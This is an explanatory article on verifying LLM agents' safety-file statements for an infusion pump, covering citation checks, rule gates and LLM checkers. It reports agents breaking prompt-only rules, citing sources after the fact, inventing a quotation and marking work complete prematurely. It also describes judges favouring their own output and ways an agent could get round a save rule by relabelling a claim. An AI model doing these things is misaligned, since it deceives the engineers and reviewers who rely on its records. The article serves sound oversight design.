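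An obsolete passage can therefore be worse than none. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), models declined to answer far less often when a passage supported a wrong answer than when the evidence was missing. This held in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and instructions. Both this study and *CLADE* used small models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current ones. A maker can test its own agent by asking it the same question twice, first with TR-07 removed from a test collection and then with a misleading report in its place.

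Even when a model has the right passage, it may copy a detail wrongly. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 errors by cause. Only 19 came from failed retrieval, while 53 were errors in exact details, such as commands, field names and version numbers. Software, rather than an LLM, should therefore copy identifiers and release numbers straight from the register.

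The agent also needs to save the passages it used, because repeating the request may produce different ones. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, asked commercial models whether public FDA documents for blood glucose meters met certain requirements. Each model received the same 70 requests five times on the same day. Across these repeats, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed directly from Anthropic, changed its verdict on 11 requests and cited different passages on 23.

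Suzuki also built a system that gave identical results on every run, as long as the type of graphics processor and the software settings stayed the same. It searches only the documents for the device in question and records a digital fingerprint of each step's output, so an auditor can recreate what the reviewer saw. Suzuki did not measure whether the answers were correct.

### Choosing where to keep the links

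Makers can store documents and links in a vector index, a knowledge graph or structured tables. A knowledge graph is a database of items and the named relations between them, such as "TR-07 tests SR-12". Structured tables are closer to the requirement lists and risk tables that most makers already have.

| Form | Best use | How links go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vector index | Finding text that uses different wording | It stores similarity, so links survive only if each passage carries its identifiers |
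| Knowledge graph | Following several relations, from a hazard to its test | An LLM that builds the graph may miss a relation or merge two versions |
| Structured tables | Looking up exact identifiers, versions and approvals | They contain only the links that somebody entered |

Gangopadhyay and colleagues leave the choice open and allow combinations, but they require each search to return the identifier, version, section and type of relation along with the text.

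Converting everything to a graph does not guarantee sound links. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested a standard graph system that had no concept of versions and was not tuned for their documents. It did worse than ordinary RAG with all four LLMs. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) describes a graph of nuclear safety documents. In 38 of 200 cases, the agent's answer was judged correct, but a reviewer could not fully verify it from the retrieved part of the graph.

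The pump maker would do best to keep approved identifiers, versions and links in tables, and use vector search for the text, filtered by values from those tables. It can generate a graph from the same tables if engineers need to follow long chains of links.

### The source-linked safety item

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose keeping a record, which they call a source-linked safety item, for each statement an agent drafts. The record holds the statement, the evidence behind it, the reviewer's decision and any later changes. The example below is the item for the agent's statement about SR-12.

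| Field | What it holds | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Item ID | A permanent reference | SI-31 |
| Item type | Hazard, risk control, claim or similar | Claim about a risk control |
| Device link | The function, component or use concerned | Blockage alarm at 5 mL/h, **release 1.1** |
| Source evidence | Documents, versions and links | SR-12, version 3; TR-07, version 2, results table, **tested on release 1.0** |
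| Generated statement | The agent's proposed wording | Release 1.1 meets SR-12 |
| Rationale | Why the agent proposed it | The measured delay of 216 seconds is below the 300-second limit |
| Assumptions | Conditions an expert has to check | The delay has not changed since release 1.0 |
| Uncertainty flags | Weak support, conflicts, duplicates or missing evidence | The releases do not match; no test of release 1.1 found |
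| Reviewer decision | Accept, reject, edit, merge or split | Reject |
| Reviewer justification | A short reason for the decision | The threshold is now 450 mmHg, which gives a calculated delay of 324 seconds |
| Change history | Later changes, affected items and renewed approval | New test of release 1.1 requested |

The two entries in bold show the error. The published list of fields includes a version under source evidence but has no separate field for the release the testers used. If the maker recorded only "TR-07, version 2", the item would look sound. The test record should already contain the release number, so the maker only has to copy it.

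The assumptions field is less dependable because it lists only the assumptions the agent noticed. An agent that noticed it was assuming an unchanged delay might well have checked the threshold. A reviewer should be similarly cautious about the rationale and treat both fields as places to start looking. Matching release numbers would not prove the statement either, because a separate check must still confirm that the cited passage supports it.

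The safety item is part of a proposed framework that nobody has yet evaluated. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare the framework with plain prompting and with ordinary retrieval, using unpublished or newly built device cases and analyses by experts. They will also measure review time, which could decide whether the method is practical, because 400 hazard entries with 11 fields each come to 4,400 fields, and reviewers may start to skim.

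### Finding what a change affects

The same links help when a requirement changes. Suppose doctors advise that 300 seconds is too long and the maker shortens the limit in SR-12 to 240 seconds. Once somebody approves version 4 of SR-12, the software can find the affected items as follows.

1. It lists every item that cites version 3 of SR-12, including the claim in SI-31, the alarm's entry in the risk file and the test procedure.
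2. It follows the links from those items to others that depend on them, such as TR-07 and the summary of remaining risks.
3. It marks each one for review and retrieves the earlier reviewers' decisions.
4. The agent may propose new wording, but a qualified person has to approve it again.

The type of link helps the reviewer decide what to redo. A new limit does not affect the measurement in TR-07, so release 1.0 still has a delay of 216 seconds and passes with 24 seconds to spare. But the engineers have to recalculate the highest permitted threshold, which falls from about 417 to 333 mmHg. If the threshold changes instead, SR-12 stays the same, but the maker needs a new measurement.

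Sometimes a specification changes and no document mentions the change. The specification for release 1.0 gives a threshold of 300 mmHg and the one for release 1.1 gives 450 mmHg, and neither refers to the other value. To catch such changes, Stuhlmann and colleagues compare consecutive versions in advance and store the differences as searchable records. With one LLM, this raised accuracy on questions about unstated changes from 59% to 86%. For a numerical setting, an ordinary file comparison is simpler and more reliable.

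Following links finds only the passages that somebody has linked. The pump's user manual might specify an alarm "within five minutes" without citing SR-12, and a keyword search for "300 seconds" would miss that passage too. The maker should also run a vector search for passages about the alarm delay and have an engineer read the results.

A maker with a fully repeatable system can also rerun all its assessments after a change and compare the results, as Suzuki suggests. Some differences will be false alarms. When Suzuki switched to a different graphics processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the model received identical text. An unchanged verdict also does not prove that a change had no effect. If the search keeps returning TR-07 and never finds the new threshold, the agent will give the same wrong answer as before.

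## Checking that the cited source supports the statement

In safety item SI-31, the agent cites SR-12 and TR-07 for its statement that release 1.1 meets the requirement. A support check compares such a statement with the cited passage. Several simpler checks look similar, and the TR-07 citation passes two of them.

| Question | How to answer it | The agent's citation of TR-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in the document register | Yes, version 2 |
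| Does it contain the quoted words or number? | Search the text | Yes, 216 seconds |
| Does it support the statement? | Compare the whole statement with the passage | No, the testers used release 1.0 |
| Did the agent use it? | Change or remove the source and run the agent again | The text alone cannot settle this |

Software can look up a document or search for a number with a fixed procedure, but these checks can miss a source that doesn't support the statement. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in three leading models. The models read the abstracts of 200 cancer trials, answered whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both, and copied out a sentence as evidence. Depending on the model, the quote appeared word for word in the abstract in 83% to 91% of runs. But a separate LLM judged that the quote supported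 only 48% to 79% of the answers that came with evidence.

### Splitting, pairing and grading

A support check works on one claim at a time. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, this is because readers struggle to trace individual facts in a long answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the draft into claims that are each true or false on their own.
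2. Pair each claim with the exact passage the agent cites, together with that document's entry in the register.
3. Grade the support as direct, partial, none or contradiction.
4. Send back every claim without direct support. Somebody then narrows the wording, finds a better source or deletes the claim.

Suppose the agent wrote that release 1.1 meets SR-12 because the alarm sounded after 216 seconds at 5 mL/h, within the 300-second limit.

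| Single claim | Passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The limit at 5 mL/h is 300 seconds | SR-12, version 3 | Direct |
| In the test at 5 mL/h, the alarm sounded after 216 seconds | TR-07, results table | Direct |
| The pump in the test ran release 1.1 | TR-07, cover page: release 1.0 | Contradiction |
| Release 1.1 meets SR-12 | SR-12 and TR-07 together | None |

Both numbers pass, but the conclusion is false. The contradiction appears in the third row, which contains a claim the agent only implied, that the test covered release 1.1. A program that splits the sentence by its wording would miss this row, and whoever grades the last claim might see "pass" in the results table and approve it. The maker should therefore require every claim about a test to name the release, the test conditions and the document version, even if the draft does not mention them.

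Partial support causes the most disagreement. If the agent wrote that the alarm is fast enough at every flow rate, TR-07 would support this only for 5 mL/h. In *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three people with biomedical training each graded 100 pairs of claims and article abstracts on a five-step scale, from strong contradiction to strong agreement. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final grade for each pair. Their original grades matched the final ones for only 54, 57 and 69 pairs. With the scale reduced to contradiction, neutral and agreement, the figures rose to 73, 75 and 78.

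In one of the study's examples, a claim names four treatments for post-traumatic stress, but the source discusses only two. A model classified this as partial agreement, while the official label was neutral. Reviewers of a safety file can treat partial support as a failure and cut the claim down to the part the source covers, without having to decide which label is right.

### Citation precision and recall

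Two measures summarise the results for a whole document. Precision concerns the citations and recall concerns the statements:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a source

Suppose the agent writes a summary with ten statements that need a source. Two have no citation, and the other eight have 12 citations between them. Nine of the 12 citations support their statement, so precision is 9/12, or 75%. Seven of the ten statements have full support, so recall is 7/10, or 70%.

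An agent can raise its precision without improving anything that matters. If it adds five correct citations to the sentence "the pump has a blockage alarm", precision rises to 14/17, or 82%. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a real answer about a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to the length of the coma, which the user had asked about. A maker should therefore report the two measures separately for claims that affect safety.

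Both measures also don't show how errors add up over a long document. If each statement has a 98% chance of being fully supported and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 statements in a document are fully supported is only 36%.

### How often citations hold up

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, split each response into statements and checked them against the cited sources, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found that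 GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of judgements about sources.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had to find its sources on the open web. An agent that works from a maker's approved documents has an easier task. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark is closer to that task, since it supplies the document and tells the model to use nothing else. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, the benchmark has 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word). A response counts as accurate only if it properly answers the request and the document supports every claim that needs support.

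*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.2% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. A single unsupported claim fails a response, so the share of supported claims is much higher than these scores suggest. For example, if each claim had a 98.6% chance of being supported, a model would score about 75% on responses of 20 claims.

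The scores depend heavily on the judges, which are themselves LLMs. LLM Stats lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% on the original benchmark. Google later changed the judges and their instructions but kept the same prompts, and the later version of the model scored 74.2%. The drop may partly reflect differences between the two versions, but the stricter judging probably explains much of it.

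The new judges are not very accurate either. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts below follow from the study's published figures.

| Judge | Caught, of 68 responses with unsupported claims | Wrongly flagged, of 252 supported responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

A judge that approved everything would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than either of these judges. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a support checker, because most claims are supported and a checker can score well while missing the unsupported ones. The maker needs to know the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate, measured on the maker's own documents.

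Judging single claims is also difficult. On five sets of biomedical claims, the large models that Jin and colleagues tested averaged 72% to 74% accuracy. Some of the apparent errors came from ambiguous claims and doubtful labels. A model with only three billion parameters did about as well after training for this task, so a maker with confidential files could run such a checker on its own computers.

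The prompt writers for FACTS were told to avoid tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. A high score would therefore show little about whether a model can do the reasoning that matters for the pump, such as recognizing that a higher threshold delays the alarm.

### HAIMEDA, a report writer with built-in checks

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. It checks the reports without using an LLM as a judge. They argue that a model that checks its own text has the same biases that produced the errors. The cases are confidential, so everything runs on a local computer, including a fairly small language model that the developers trained further on 899 past reports.

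#### The input gate

Before the model writes a chapter, HAIMEDA checks whether it has enough information. One of its rules is

ready = (device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The expert can either identify the device fully or describe the damage and name the party involved. If the serial number is missing, the left-hand bracket fails, but the chapter can still go ahead on the right-hand one. HAIMEDA blocks the model only if both fail.

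Another rule asks for more information when the input contains a safety-critical term:

safe to proceed = ¬critical term ∨ (failure mode ∧ risk class).

Here ¬ means "not". The rule requires the expert to enter both a failure mode and a risk class only when such a term is present. The software evaluates these formulas with the tableau method, which breaks a formula into branches and tests whether any branch holds. A missing mandatory entry stops the process, while a smaller gap may only produce a warning.

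The pump maker could write a similar rule for statements that a release meets a requirement:

ready = requirement ∧ release ∧ (test of this release ∨ approved reason to reuse an older test).

For release 1.1, both options in the bracket fail, so the agent could not write its false sentence. But the gate checks only that entries are present, so if somebody had wrongly registered TR-07 as a test of release 1.1, the agent could still write the sentence.

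#### Comparing the report with its input

After the model writes a chapter, HAIMEDA extracts dates, identifiers, numbers, phrases and statements from the input and the output. It compares them to find possible inventions, which appear only in the output, and possible omissions, which appear only in the input. The expert sees these discrepancies and decides what to correct.

The software checks that dates, identifiers and numbers match exactly, apart from differences in format. It accepts 03.11.2024 as a match for 2024-11-03 but flags an identifier that differs from the one in the input.

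Prose needs a looser comparison, because the model can express the same fact in different words. HAIMEDA calculates five similarity scores for each pair of statements. Two count shared words and keywords, one gives extra weight to rare words, and two compare meaning using embeddings. The software combines them into a weighted score and calculates a confidence value from how closely the five scores agree. By default, it treats two statements as a match if the combined score is above 45% and the confidence is above 40%.

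Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times, using genuine statements, statements with deliberate errors, and texts from which they had removed important information.

| What HAIMEDA checks | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | Exact matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
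| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Exact matching missed 17% of invented values. Comparing two values is easy, but the software must first recognise a value in the text using hand-written patterns. A pattern written for "release 1.1" may miss "the new version". Copying release numbers from the register avoids much of this problem.

Similarity scores are least reliable for the details that matter most for the pump, such as release numbers. "Release 1.0 meets SR-12" and "release 1.1 meets SR-12" have nearly the same words and meaning, so a source that states the true one would make the false one look well supported too. Sigloch and Benzmüller found the same difficulty with slightly altered identifiers inside sentences, and with stock phrases that were typical of a chapter but wrong for the case. Missing statements were even harder to detect, because the software has no sentence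 to compare and must infer the gap from the lack of a good match.

The researchers give no false alarm rate, although their tests included correct statements. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the system caught 72% of invented statements by judging well or by flagging many statements, including correct ones. The researchers also created the test errors themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

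HAIMEDA also gives each chapter an overall score, which is the weighted share of items that passed. A date or identifier has a weight of 0.5, a number 0.4, and a phrase or statement 0.2. In a chapter with six dates and identifiers, five numbers and ten statements, the weights add up to 7. One false statement lowers the score only to 6.8/7, or 97%, even if that statement is the chapter's conclusion. A maker should therefore look at each failed item and not accept a document on its overall score.

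#### Time saved and time added

The expert wrote three standardised reports with HAIMEDA and three without. With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long and searching through documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%, excluding device inspections and telephone calls, which the system does not affect. With six reports and one expert, the result is only a rough indication, and Sigloch and Benzmüller do not report how many errors remained in the finished reports.

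The time saved depends on how much of the original work was review. The published changes would fit a ten-hour report with 7.6 hours of writing, 1.2 of searching and 1.2 of review. With HAIMEDA, these become 3.8, 0.8 and 2.4 hours, for a total of seven. But if a hazard analysis took five hours of writing, two of searching and three of review, the same changes would give 2.5, 1.3 and 6 hours, saving the team only about ten minutes.

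### Whether the agent used the source it cites

An agent can write a true statement from what its model learned in training, then search the documents for a passage that agrees. The source exists, contains the words and supports the statement, but the agent did not use it to write the statement. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model may have learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital and then cite a document that confirms it. The answer looks the same whether or not the model used that document.

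To look for signs of this, Wallat and colleagues had the model Command R+ answer questions using five documents. They then copied a few words from each answer into a document that the model had not cited for those words, and asked again. When they added the words to a relevant document that the model had not cited at all, the model cited that document in 57% of the cases where the statement reappeared, compared with 12% for a random document.

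*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved this way, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful.

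These tests show that models often place citations by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model may well have read the Ledger article. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for reliance on memory. They took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, and changed it everywhere in the passages. A model that still gave the original date must have relied on memory. Across six small open models, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could decide. The rate depended on how far they moved the date. For one model, it was 4.6% with a shift of two to five years and 16.3% with a shift of more than a century. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory.

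The team also ran these answers through a standard support checker, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It could not tell which answers came from memory and which relied on the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, but the experiment's passages contained a different date, so a good checker should have noticed the conflict. For one model, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 answers from memory and in 96.5% of the cited answers that relied on the passages. A simple search for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. For the pump, software should compare "216" and "261" exactly before any language model judges the rest of the sentence.

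#### When it matters for a safety file

If TR-07 supports a statement about release 1.0, the statement is sound however the agent produced it. Whether the agent actually used the source matters more when documents change. Suppose the agent copies "216 seconds" from an old summary and attaches TR-07 afterwards. The testers later find a timing error and issue a corrected report that gives 226 seconds. The agent may keep writing 216 because it never took the figure from TR-07. Public standards carry a similar risk, since a model may rely on an earlier edition it learned in training but cite the current one.

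When an agent adds a citation after writing a statement, it also searches for a passage that agrees with the statement. It stops once it finds one, and may never look for a passage that contradicts the statement. A reviewer should search separately for contrary evidence, such as changes to the pressure threshold since the test.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a formula for testing the effect of a document on a claim:

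score = probability of the claim with the document − probability of the claim without it.

If the agent writes "216 seconds" in 19 of 20 runs with TR-07 and in none of 20 without it, the score is 0.95. If it still writes the figure in 18 of 20 runs without the report, the score is 0.05, and the figure must also be available somewhere else. A low score does not prove that the agent ignored TR-07, since another document may contain the same result. To investigate further, the maker can change the figure to 231 in a test copy of TR-07 and see which number the agent writes. The maker should run this test on an isolated copy of the files so that the false figure cannot reach a real record.

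Such tests require many runs, so they suit a sample of important claims. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods to find a signal that needs less computation. The best kind measured how much the retrieved text changed the model's probabilities at the disputed word, but it was not accurate enough to decide which citations to flag.

### Errors that pass a support check

A support check doesn't test whether the source itself is correct. If SR-12 contains the wrong limit of 3,000 seconds, a statement that copies it will still be rated as having direct support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's adequacy for the user's situation and intended action as a separate question, and points to the source's date, study design, population and institutional authority. For a test report, the register entry covers most of these details, and software can check them. Validation is where the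 300-second limit is checked for whether it suits the patient.

Conclusions that combine several documents are also difficult to check, because no single passage states them. In release 1.1, the alarm sounds after 324 seconds, but no document contains that number. It depends on the threshold, the tubing's compliance and the flow rate, which come from three different documents. A check that compares each claim with one passage would find no support for it. The agent should instead list each input as a claim with its own source and give the formula, and ordinary software should repeat the calculation. An engineer still has to confirm that the formula applies.

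If the maker judges its agent mainly by citation precision and recall, it may push the agent towards copying facts instead of drawing conclusions. The summary would then score higher with the sourced figure of 216 seconds than with 324 seconds, even though the second figure, which nobody has measured, is the one that shows the danger.

Citation precision and recall also ignore omissions. If the agent leaves out the new threshold, every remaining sentence can still be fully supported. HAIMEDA's comparison in the other direction, from input to output, helps, although it caught only 65% of missing statements. It can detect an omission only if the missing statement was in the input. If the search never retrieved the change note, the threshold is missing from both the input and the output, so the comparison shows no difference. Finding a hazard that nobody has written down takes a method that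 does not start from the documents.

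## Checks by fixed rules and by a second language model

A support check compares a sentence with its source, but an agent also changes the maker's records. It saves hazard entries, links tests to requirements, changes the status of items and reports that tasks are finished. Software can examine each of these actions when the agent proposes it and refuse the bad ones. It can use rule checks or an LLM checker, a second language model that judges the agent's output.

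### Rules that run before an action takes effect

In a well-designed system, the agent cannot write to the database directly. It sends a request, such as "save this statement with these two citations", and ordinary software checks the request before carrying it out. A wrong entry that fails the check is never saved. If the check ran overnight instead, a colleague or another agent might copy the entry into a report before the error was caught.

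The pump maker could start with five rules.

| Rule | Example of a request the software refuses |
|---|---|
| Required fields | A hazard entry without a severity |
| Valid identifiers | A citation of TR-70, which does not exist |
| Current versions | A citation of version 2 of SR-12 when version 3 is in force |
| Complete trace links | A risk control with no requirement behind it |
| Permitted status changes | A move from "draft" to "approved" by the agent |

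The last rule protects the human review, because it holds however persuasive the agent's text is.

A maker could put the same rules in the agent's instructions, but an LLM follows instructions only most of the time. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that can cancel a flight the passenger has already taken, because the rule against it exists only in the agent's prompt. On the set of customer-service tasks that includes this example, GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. A better model breaks fewer rules, but only a check in the surrounding software can guarantee that a particular action never happens.

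The team then analysed the requirements in three test sets for agents and found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in the agent's request. The agents completed at least as many tasks with the rules as without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a clear reason prompts the agent to try a safe alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

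Those three test sets were unusual in stating their requirements precisely. Of the 80 test sets the team reviewed, 85% gave no verifiable requirement. Safety files present the same problem, because no program can enforce "do not overstate the evidence" until someone defines what counts as overstating.

### The rule that stops the TR-07 claim

For the agent's statement about the blockage alarm, the maker needs a more specific rule. The software saves a statement that release R meets requirement Q only if at least one cited document

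1. is an approved test report in its current version,
2. tests requirement Q,
3. covers release R, and
4. records a pass.

The agent has to enter R (here 1.1) and Q (here SR-12) in separate fields of its request. The software takes everything else from the document register. TR-07 meets the first, second and fourth conditions but covers release 1.0, so the software refuses the request and returns a reason: "TR-07 covers release 1.0. Cite a test of release 1.1 or request one." This rule tests what the agent tries to save, whereas HAIMEDA's input gate runs before the model writes anything.

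An agent may get round the rule without intending to deceive, by changing its request until the software accepts it. It might leave the release field empty, but the rule on required fields prevents this. It might relabel the claim as "background information", a type that has no rule, so the software should refuse any type of statement that has no check of its own. The agent might also move the sentence into a free-text comment, which rules on fields do not cover. The maker can leave out free-text comments or send them all to a reviewer.

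The rule also needs an exception for reusing an older test when a named engineer has approved the reason, for example that a release changes only the display's colour.

### How an LLM checker works

Fixed rules can compare values, but some checks require reading the text. For example, a test report may describe a result as "probably within the limit" while the agent writes "within the limit". A program that compares fields would miss this difference because both sentences have the right identifiers.

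*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes in detail an LLM checker that Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues built at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The checker assesses every change to the records that passes the fixed rules.

The checker receives the proposed action, the cited sources, every other source the agent could open, earlier work products, the task and the written policy for that task. It does not receive the correct answer. The pump example shows why it needs the uncited sources: the problem with TR-07 is visible only when it is compared with the specification that raised the threshold to 450 mmHg.

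The prompt instructs the checking model to assess whether the sources support the statement's degree of certainty, what it affirms or denies, and its timing, such as "new" or "unchanged". The model also checks for unresolved contradictions between sources and any other lack of support. When the agent reports completion or forwards its work, the model looks for relevant omissions too. The prompt also tells the model to treat text in the documents as data, so that it doesn't take a sentence such as "record this as approved" in a letter as an instruction.

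The checker allows or blocks the action and gives a code and a reason. The software passes the reason to the agent, which may revise each blocked action up to twice. If the checker returns no decision, the software blocks the action.

In one published example, a lump in a patient's lung had grown from 12 to 17 mm. The latest scan report recommended a biopsy, but in a letter, the patient's doctor wrote that the patient considered the lump stable. The agent ignored the letter but tried to record the investigation as completed. A fixed rule blocked the entry because one cited report belonged to another examination, and the checker, a second language model, blocked it because the agent had invented a quotation. The agent corrected both faults but still marked the investigation as "completed", so the checker blocked the entry again, citing the recommended biopsy. The third version recorded the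 change of plan, and the software saved it.

A plain text search would also have caught the invented quotation, and more reliably. The second block needed a language model to infer that an investigation is not complete while a biopsy is outstanding.

### Models judging their own work

The simplest arrangement uses one model as both agent and checker. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this arrangement in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When an output failed a requirement, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to mark the requirement as met if the judge had generated the output itself.

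The bias varied widely in size. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own failures than those of unrelated models, although it judged 97% of all cases correctly. On the instruction-following tests, only two of 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

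Where the draft appears in the conversation also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same piece of work in a new conversation and in the conversation that had produced it. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good work from bad. AUROC is the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On programming tasks, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the code in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it rated the code in the same reply. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

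A maker can avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for each check and supplying the draft as input. The maker should also test the checker on its agent's real drafts, because Khullar and colleagues found that the bias shrank or vanished when the stored examples came from other models or from people. A test on such examples can therefore make a self-checking agent look better than it is.

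### Errors that two models share

A checker from another developer may still accept the same false statements as the agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models that judge the same claims both accept a false one:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. Of 1,000 false claims, both would accept 5 if their errors were unrelated (ρ = 0), about 22 if the correlation were 0.26, and about 29 if it were 0.36. They could both accept at most 50. The maker therefore cannot find how many false claims get past both models by multiplying p₁ by p₂.

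Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across 15 open models, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. When the team used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

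The study also describes a test that needs no answer key. The maker writes pairs of opposite claims, such as "a higher threshold lengthens the alarm delay" and "a higher threshold shortens the alarm delay", and asks both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

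Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a support check asks. The equivalent number of independent votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

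A panel of judges can still be worthwhile when their errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 independent votes but beat each individual judge. Better models will not necessarily reduce the overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of decision models, a different type of automated judge, also coincided with those of LLMs, even with each vendor's more expensive version.

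When the maker chooses a checker, measured accuracy therefore matters much more than whether the model comes from a different developer. The rule on release numbers is a more independent check than any of these models because it does not interpret the text.

### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

The Charité team tested its rules and its checker together in October 2026. The task was clinical documentation rather than device development, but much like the pump agent, the agents had to compile a record from documents of different ages and origins.

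Three radiologists revised 48 invented cases until they agreed on them. The cases covered three tasks, with 16 cases each: recording a finding and who had been told of it, preparing material for a meeting of cancer specialists, and updating the status of a recommended follow-up. Every case had a clean variant, and 43 also had a variant with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong lung. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, attempted all 91 variants under each of three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 attempts.

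The first set of checks, permissions only, covered basics such as access rights and input formats. The second added 11 rules, such as requiring that a cited document exist, be current and belong to the same patient and examination. The third added the LLM checker. A program that used no language model then compared what each agent had saved with the radiologists' answers. An error counted as serious if it could have had an immediate consequence for the patient.

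| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | 95% confidence interval | Clean variants | Misleading variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 12.7% to 26.2% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 11.0% to 22.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Permissions, rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 8.0% to 18.4% | 8.3% | 17.4% |

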